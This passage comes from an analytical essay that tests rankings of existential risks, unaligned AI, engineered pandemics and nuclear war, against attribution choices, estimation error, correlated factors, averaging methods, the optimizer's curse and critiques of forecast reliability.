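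Wars that actually happen can't close the rest of the gap. Even if a war left governments too weak to handle AI safely, the resulting catastrophe would depend on the war happening first, so the total risk from wars stays below Ord's 5%. Ord was also sceptical of arguments that depend on two disasters coinciding, because two independent events that each have a 1 in 100 chance have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of both happening. The risk from the threat of war isn't limited to 5%, since the threat could lead rival governments to rush AI or weapons projects even in a century without a war.

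Ord speculated that the strain climate change puts on governments might raise the biggest risks by about a tenth. The table is based on the assumption that the threat of nuclear war raises AI and engineered-pandemic risk by the same proportion.

| Increase in AI and pandemic risk due to the threat | Percentage points this adds | Nuclear total with Ord's 0.1% | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 | 1.3% | Still third |
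| 32% | 3.2 | 3.3% | Level with pandemics |
| 289% | 9.9 | 10% | Level with AI |

The combined AI and pandemic risk is 13.3%. If the threat raised it by a tenth, it would have been 12.1% without the threat, and the difference is the 1.2 percentage points in the top row. Nuclear war would tie with AI only if the threat had nearly quadrupled both risks.

The button test leaves the risk that nuclear tension adds to AI in both rows. An analyst who wants to count every point once has to subtract from AI whatever moves to nuclear war. If the threat affects only AI, the tie comes when 4.95 of AI's 10 points have moved:

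0.1% + 4.95% = 10% − 4.95%

The threat of nuclear war would have to account for about half of all AI risk. For the superforecasters, the share is 40% (0.15 of their 0.38 points). With the button test, the shares are 99% for Ord and 81% for the superforecasters.

A fair comparison would also count how much AI and pandemics increase other risks. For instance, AI might make nuclear war more likely, which would widen its lead under the button test.

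### When AI helps to cause a war or a pandemic

A nuclear war started by an AI system, or a pathogen that a terrorist designed using AI, could go in either of two rows of a ranking, and authors seldom explain which they chose. In a comment under *How bad could a war get?*, Koehler suggested that AI used as a weapon should perhaps count as great-power conflict, since 80,000 Hours' article on AI does not discuss it much. That is a sensible way to organize a website, but it moves risk from AI to great-power conflict.

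The same disaster could be counted under two of the tournament's questions. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about "incidents involving nuclear weapons", which would include a nuclear war started by AI. It also asked for the chance that AI would cause extinction, and forecasters' teams listed nuclear weapons and bioweapons among the ways it might. The overlap can't be larger than the nuclear figure of 0.074%, and subtracting all of that from AI's 0.38% would leave 0.31%, still about four times the nuclear risk.

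Attribution matters more for pandemics. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median forecast of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity was a 0.3% yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median rose to 1.5% if large language models (LLMs) gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. If LLMs caused the whole increase, they would account for four fifths of the 1.5% risk.

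Applying that share to Ord's engineered-pandemic figure would move 2.7 of its 3.3 percentage points to AI, leaving pandemics at 0.7% and raising AI to 12.7%. Pandemics would still rank above nuclear war, and would equal it only if AI were responsible for 97% of the engineered-pandemic risk.

Four fifths may well be too high. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports forecasts made after a randomised trial of LLM help with laboratory work. Forecasters expected the chance of a human-caused outbreak to double if a later trial found a fivefold benefit from LLMs. On that estimate AI would account for half the risk, and Ord's figures would become 11.7% for AI and 1.7% for pandemics. Both studies concern outbreaks far too small to threaten civilisation, so the shares may not hold for the worst cases. And if Ord already counted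 some AI-assisted pandemics under AI, moving them again would count them twice.

Transfers in the other direction, from AI to pandemics, could change which hazard ranks first. If a third of Ord's AI risk came from engineered pathogens, and an analyst moved that third to the pandemic row, both hazards would stand at 6.7%.

### Break-even values for every pair

The table shows each tie reached either by raising the lower-ranked hazard's conditional probability or by lowering the higher-ranked hazard's. Ord's pandemic rows assume a p of 20%, and his AI rows give q because he did not state a probability of permanence. The expert rows combine estimates from groups that each judged their own subject.

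| Estimates | Lower and higher hazard | Lower hazard's conditional probability: now → break-even | Multiple needed | Or the higher hazard's factor falls to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Nuclear war, AI | 2% → 200% (impossible) | 100 | q = 1% |
| Ord | Engineered pandemics, AI | 17% → 50% | 3 | q = 33% |
| Ord | Nuclear war, engineered pandemics | 2% → 67% | 33 | 0.5%, from 17% |
| Superforecasters | Nuclear weapons, AI | 1.9% → 9.5% | 5.1 | 3.5%, from 18% |
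| Superforecasters | Engineered pathogens, AI | 1.3% → 48% | 38 | 0.5%, from 18% |
| Superforecasters | Engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons | 1.3% → 9.3% | 7.4 | 0.25%, from 1.9% |
| Experts | Nuclear weapons, AI | 6.9% → 38% | 5.5 | 4.6%, from 25% |
| Experts | Engineered pathogens, AI | 33% → 100% | 3 | 8.3%, from 25% |
| Experts | Nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens | 6.9% → 12.5% | 1.8 | 18%, from 33% |

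## Testing the ranking against errors in the estimates

Each break-even value assumes that all the other figures are right. Ord claims only that each of his could easily be three times too high or too low. A threefold error in either direction gives these ranges:

| Hazard | Three times lower | Ord's estimate | Three times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 3.3% | 10% | 30% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1.1% | 3.3% | 10% |
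| Nuclear war | 0.03% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

If the AI estimate is three times too high, or the engineered pandemic estimate is three times too low, the two risks are equal. If both errors occur, pandemics are the greater risk by three to one. The same errors in the AI and nuclear estimates would still leave AI 11 times as dangerous as nuclear war. Those two risks would be equal if the AI estimate were ten times too high and the nuclear estimate ten times too low.

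Aird thought Ord's factor of three was too precise. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, he writes that it may be reasonable to remain unsure of the order of magnitude even after a decade of research. He adds that the uncertainty is lopsided at the top of the table, because a 10% risk can't be a hundred times higher but could be a hundred times lower. A commenter suggested that Ord was only describing the error from rounding to the nearest power of ten. On a logarithmic scale, the halfway point between adjacent powers of ten is a factor of about 3.2 from each, so an estimate rounded correctly is off by at most about that much. This explanation fits 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000, but not 1 in 30, which is itself about halfway between two powers of ten.

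The spread of published figures supports Aird. Other estimates of nuclear risk range from one-twentieth of Ord's to 16 times his. Ord's estimate is also the product of two factors, so it combines the errors in both. If those errors are independent and about equally large, each factor has to be within a factor of about 2.2 for the product to be within a factor of three. The chance of war would then have to be between 2.3% and 11%, and the conditional probability between 0.9% and 4.3%. The 80,000 Hours figures imply a conditional probability of 0.1% for a similar event.

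The next table shows how often errors of different sizes would put two of Ord's hazards in the wrong order. It assumes that about two thirds of estimates miss by no more than the typical error, that larger errors are steadily rarer, and that errors for different hazards are unrelated.

| Typical error | Pandemics really exceed AI | Nuclear war really exceeds pandemics | Nuclear war really exceeds AI |
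|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 3 | 24% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Factor of 10 | 37% | 14% | 8% |
| Factor of 100 | 43% | 30% | 24% |

With errors of a factor of 100, the order of AI and pandemics is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong, but AI risk still has about a three in four chance of exceeding nuclear risk. Errors with a common cause are less likely to change the order. If Ord overestimates every risk by the same factor, for example, the ratios between his figures stay the same. With a typical error of a factor of ten and a correlation of 0.5 between hazards, the 8% in the last column falls to about 2%.

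### When two factors are uncertain together

The earlier example of an arms race showed that multiplying averages gives too low a risk when wars are both likelier and deadlier in the same circumstances. The same thing happens when a reader gives equal credence to two views of nuclear war. On the first, the chance of war is 1% and the chance that it ends humanity's potential is 0.5%. On the second, the chances are 9% and 3.5%. The averages are Ord's 5% and 2%, but their product isn't the reader's risk:

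1. The first view gives 1% × 0.5% = 0.005%.
2. The second gives 9% × 3.5% = 0.315%.
3. The average of the two is 0.16%, not 0.1%.

The extra 0.06 percentage points are the covariance of the two factors, a measure of how much they rise and fall together. If the view with the likelier war also had the milder outcome, the covariance would be negative and the risk would be 0.04%.

Nine wars in ten happen under the second view, so the conditional probability is 3.2%, not 2%. If Ord's 2% already reflects the kind of world in which a war is likely, his product of 0.1% needs no correction. If he imagined a typical world and asked how bad a war in it would be, 0.1% is probably too low.

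A product of two probabilities can't be larger than either one, so if the average conditional probability is 2%, the risk can't exceed 2%, a fifth of Ord's AI figure, however closely the factors are correlated. Correlation could raise the AI figure too. If we give equal credence to an 80% chance of superhuman AI with a 30% chance of disaster and a 20% chance of superhuman AI with a 10% chance of disaster, the averages are still Ord's 50% and 20%, but the risk is 13% instead of 10%.

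### The mean and the typical value

The more factors an estimate has, the more its result depends on how the analyst treats uncertainty about them. Bates applied this idea to six steps adapted from Carlsmith's premises in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker. The data came from a survey of 42 readers of Astral Codex Ten and two related forums, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. The questions assumed the invention of AGI and distinguished AI that escapes human control from AI that people misuse.

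Bates borrowed a method that Ord had helped to develop for estimating the number of alien civilisations:

1. For each step, pick one respondent's answer at random, so that the six answers usually come from several people.
2. Multiply the six answers.
3. Repeat 5,000 times and look at the spread of results.

About half of the results were below 3%, and around 5% were above 50%. The mean was 9.65%. Bates preferred to report the geometric mean of the odds, 1.6%, which gives a more typical value. The two means differ so much because a high answer at one step can't cancel a low answer at another. For example, four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and even an answer of 100% at the sixth step doesn't raise that product.

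A ranking of probabilities should use the arithmetic mean of the estimates. One commenter imagined a bet that pays only if two coins both land heads. One coin is fair, and the other has either a 2% or a 98% chance of heads, with no way to tell which. The chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, and a sensible bettor treats it as 25%, the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%, and a bettor who used that figure would turn down good bets.

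The choice between the mean and the typical value could change the order of Ord's table. Multiplied by Ord's 50% chance that superhuman AI arrives, Bates's mean becomes 4.8%, which is above Ord's figure for engineered pandemics, while the typical value becomes 0.8%, which is well below it. But it would be unfair to compare a typical value for AI with a mean for pandemics. Even 0.8% is eight times Ord's nuclear figure.

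The typical value is more useful for planning. Bates compares the problem to buying a house whose yearly chance of fire is either 1% or 50%, depending on who did the wiring. The buyer gains more by finding out who the electrician was than by preparing for the average risk. For AI, one of the most informative steps was whether a system's misuse of power would grow until it permanently disempowered nearly everyone. The self-described experts thought this about 75% likely, while the other respondents gave it roughly even odds. Carlsmith's reviewers also disagreed about this premise.

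Mixing different people's answers also lowers the result. Another commenter imagined one forecaster who gives 10% at each of six steps and another who gives 99%. Their overall probabilities are one in a million and 94%, with a mean of 47%. Picking each step's answer at random from the two forecasters gives a mean of only 2.6%, because nearly every product includes at least one 10%. When Bates kept each respondent's own six answers together, the mean rose from 9.65% to 17.3%, and the typical value from 1.6% to 2.3%. Halving the 17.3% to allow for Ord's first factor gives 8.7%, close to his 10%.

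The 1.6% also depends on a few extreme answers. Removing the highest and lowest tenth at every step raised the typical value to about 7%.

### Splitting a claim into many steps

Erik Jenner objected that multiplying survey answers makes the result too low, apart from any effect of the choice of average. Some respondents give answers near 50% because anything else feels overconfident. Others forget to assume that the earlier steps have already happened, although the question tells them to. Someone who has thought hard about these errors may avoid them, but a large survey will include many people who don't.

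The implied risk depends heavily on how the questions are framed. If someone answers 50% to every question, the implied risk is 1.6% when disaster requires six things to go wrong, but 98.4% when safety requires six things to go right. Jenner expected a survey framed the second way to produce much higher figures than Bates's, and thought it would be just as misleading.

Bates replied that a model should multiply probabilities where a disaster requires several things to happen and add them where there are several routes to it, and that people who see many routes should publish their own model. That request is fair, but it doesn't make the existing model right. A third commenter doubted that every step was necessary. For example, researchers might build dangerous systems out of curiosity even without strong incentives. Dropping the premise about strong incentives from Carlsmith's original six,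 with the rest unchanged, raises his total from 5.1% to 6.4%.

There is also a case for splitting an estimate into steps. Bates argues that people who judge a chain of events as a whole expect a middling probability when most steps are likely and one is unlikely, though the chain can never be more likely than its least likely step. Asking about each step separately exposes this mistake.

The evidence on which error is larger is mixed. The superforecasters' medians for Carlsmith's six premises multiply to about 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% they gave when asked about the whole risk. In Bates's survey, respondents' overall estimates roughly matched the products of their estimates for each step. Even so, a comparison between hazards is suspect when one figure comes from two factors and another from six. The estimate that put extinction from an engineered pandemic at 1 in 500,000 may be low partly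 because it has five steps.

### The optimizer's curse

Ranking can introduce its own error, even if no single estimate is biased. Suppose threat A has a true probability of 0.25% and threat B has one of 1%, but an analyst estimates them at 2% and 1.1%. A ranks first because the analyst overestimated it eightfold. In any noisy ranking, the top item is likely to have been overestimated, an effect known as the optimizer's curse.

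In *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, published in June 2026, titotal simulated the effect:

1. Draw the true probabilities of 100 threats from a power law with an α of 2 and a minimum of 1 in 10 million, so that threats ten times as dangerous are about a tenth as common.
2. Multiply each by a random error. About 68% of the errors are within a factor of 100, and any estimate above 100% becomes 100%.
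3. Take the threat with the highest estimate and compare it with its true probability.
4. Repeat several thousand times.

The median overestimate of the top threat's probability was a factor of about 60,000. In one run, the analyst would have estimated that probability at 6.64% when it was really 0.00002%.

The size of the overestimate depends heavily on the inputs. With 10 threats instead of 100, the median overestimate falls to around 1,000-fold. Each extra factor of ten in the typical error multiplies the overestimate by about 100. The top estimate can be too low if every setting is chosen to weaken the curse, and is about a trillion times too high if every setting is chosen to strengthen it. titotal concludes that overestimates of at least tenfold are likely, but doesn't defend a precise figure.

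A commenter called dan.pandori replied that the choice of inputs fully explains the result. The true probabilities in the simulation mostly lie within a factor of 100 of each other, while the errors span about eight orders of magnitude. titotal then widened the range of true probabilities and reduced the errors, and the median overestimate was still more than a factor of 100. Dividing only Ord's 10% for AI by 100 would give 0.1%, the same as his figure for nuclear war.

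Jack_S, another commenter, made the stronger objection that the simulation leaves out highly probable threats almost entirely. Under the power law, only about one simulation in a thousand contains a threat with a true probability of 1% or more, so a high estimate is nearly always a mistake. Anyone who thinks the arguments about AI are good evidence of a serious risk will reject the power law as a starting point. Jack_S also argued that several people independently identified AI as a danger, often long before anyone ranked it against other threats. titotal suspects instead that one early overestimate spread through a small community.

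The curse changes the order of two hazards only if one estimate is noisier than the other. titotal tested this with 50 well-understood threats, whose estimates were typically off by a factor of 10, and 50 speculative ones, whose estimates were typically off by a factor of 100. In the median case, the top speculative threat looked 175 times as dangerous as the top well-understood one but was really about a quarter as dangerous. Ord's AI figure is only 100 times his nuclear one, so titotal points out that someone who considered the AI estimate much less certain could reasonably rank nuclear war first.

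The same assumptions show how much noisier it would have to be. Under this power law, the expected true risk is approximately

estimate × e^(−σ²/2)

where σ is the natural logarithm of the typical error factor. The formula ignores the 100% ceiling and the minimum probability.

| Typical error | Divide the estimate by | Ord's AI figure becomes | Ord's nuclear figure becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 3 | 1.8 | 5.5% | 0.055% |
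| Factor of 10 | 14 | 0.7% | 0.007% |
| Factor of 25 | 178 | 0.056% | 0.0006% |

If the AI and nuclear estimates are equally noisy, AI remains 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war. The two risks tie if the nuclear estimate is typically off by a factor of 3 and the AI estimate by a factor of about 25. AI ties with engineered pandemics if the pandemic estimate is typically off by a factor of 3 and the AI estimate by a factor of only about 6.

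These corrections are only as good as the power law. Jim Buhler, a third commenter, pointed out that an analyst comparing similar charities knows roughly how effective such charities usually are, and can adjust a surprising estimate towards that average. He doubted that any such average exists across very different causes. Without one, the curse is a good reason to trust the noisier estimate less, but it doesn't show how much to divide that estimate by.

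### Whether the probabilities are fit for policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the numbers more thoroughly. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. The second is to derive the probability from a reliable theory, as astronomers can for asteroid impacts, but there is no comparable theory of technological progress and government. The third, and the only one left, is personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

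Estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 varied widely in the 2022 tournament. A quarter of the AI experts put it at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to read on the published graph.

A good track record doesn't help much either, because exaggerating rare events barely affects ordinary forecasting scores. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. Under a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% confident that the first forecaster would score better. This problem is worst near the bottom of a ranking. The second forecaster would report a true nuclear risk of 0.01% as 1% but would report a 3% AI risk correctly, reducing the ratio between them from 300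 to 3.

They also suspect that the figures for AI are too high, since people who fear AI are more likely to study it or take up forecasting. But their main point is that a government can't legitimately restrict people's freedom, for example by banning the open release of AI models, without a justification those people could reasonably accept, and that a guess isn't enough. They don't object to forecasts as academic work or as a help to private decision-makers.

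The best reply is that a government still makes a judgement when it refuses to use a number. If it spends nothing on a danger, it is acting as though the danger were small or hopeless, and that also needs a justification. Unreliable evidence for a 10% risk isn't evidence for a risk near zero. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* makes a related argument that, given the uncertainty, reasonable people should allow at least a 1% chance of superintelligent AI within five years, and that this is enough to take the problem seriously. The reply works well for research, monitoring and other precautions that cost little compared with the possible loss. It is less convincing for expensive restrictions, where the difference between 10% and 0.1% could decide whether they are worth the cost.

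Narayanan and Kapoor write about AI, but much of their argument applies to the rest of the ranking. Past wars and epidemics give some evidence about how often such events happen. But nobody has observed a worldwide industrial collapse, so there are no direct data for estimating the non-recovery probability r for any hazard.

If they are right, splitting the figures can't make the ranking reliable, because dividing one guess by another only gives another guess. It can still show which beliefs are compatible. The impossible break-even value for nuclear war against AI and the conditional probabilities above 100% for pandemics both revealed inconsistent beliefs, whether or not any of the figures are accurate.

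Splitting the estimate can also show people where they disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about the danger from AI over the next century. Two such people might find that they agree about how likely AI is to escape control and disagree only about whether anyone could regain it. They could then look for evidence on that question, even if neither could defend a number for the total risk.
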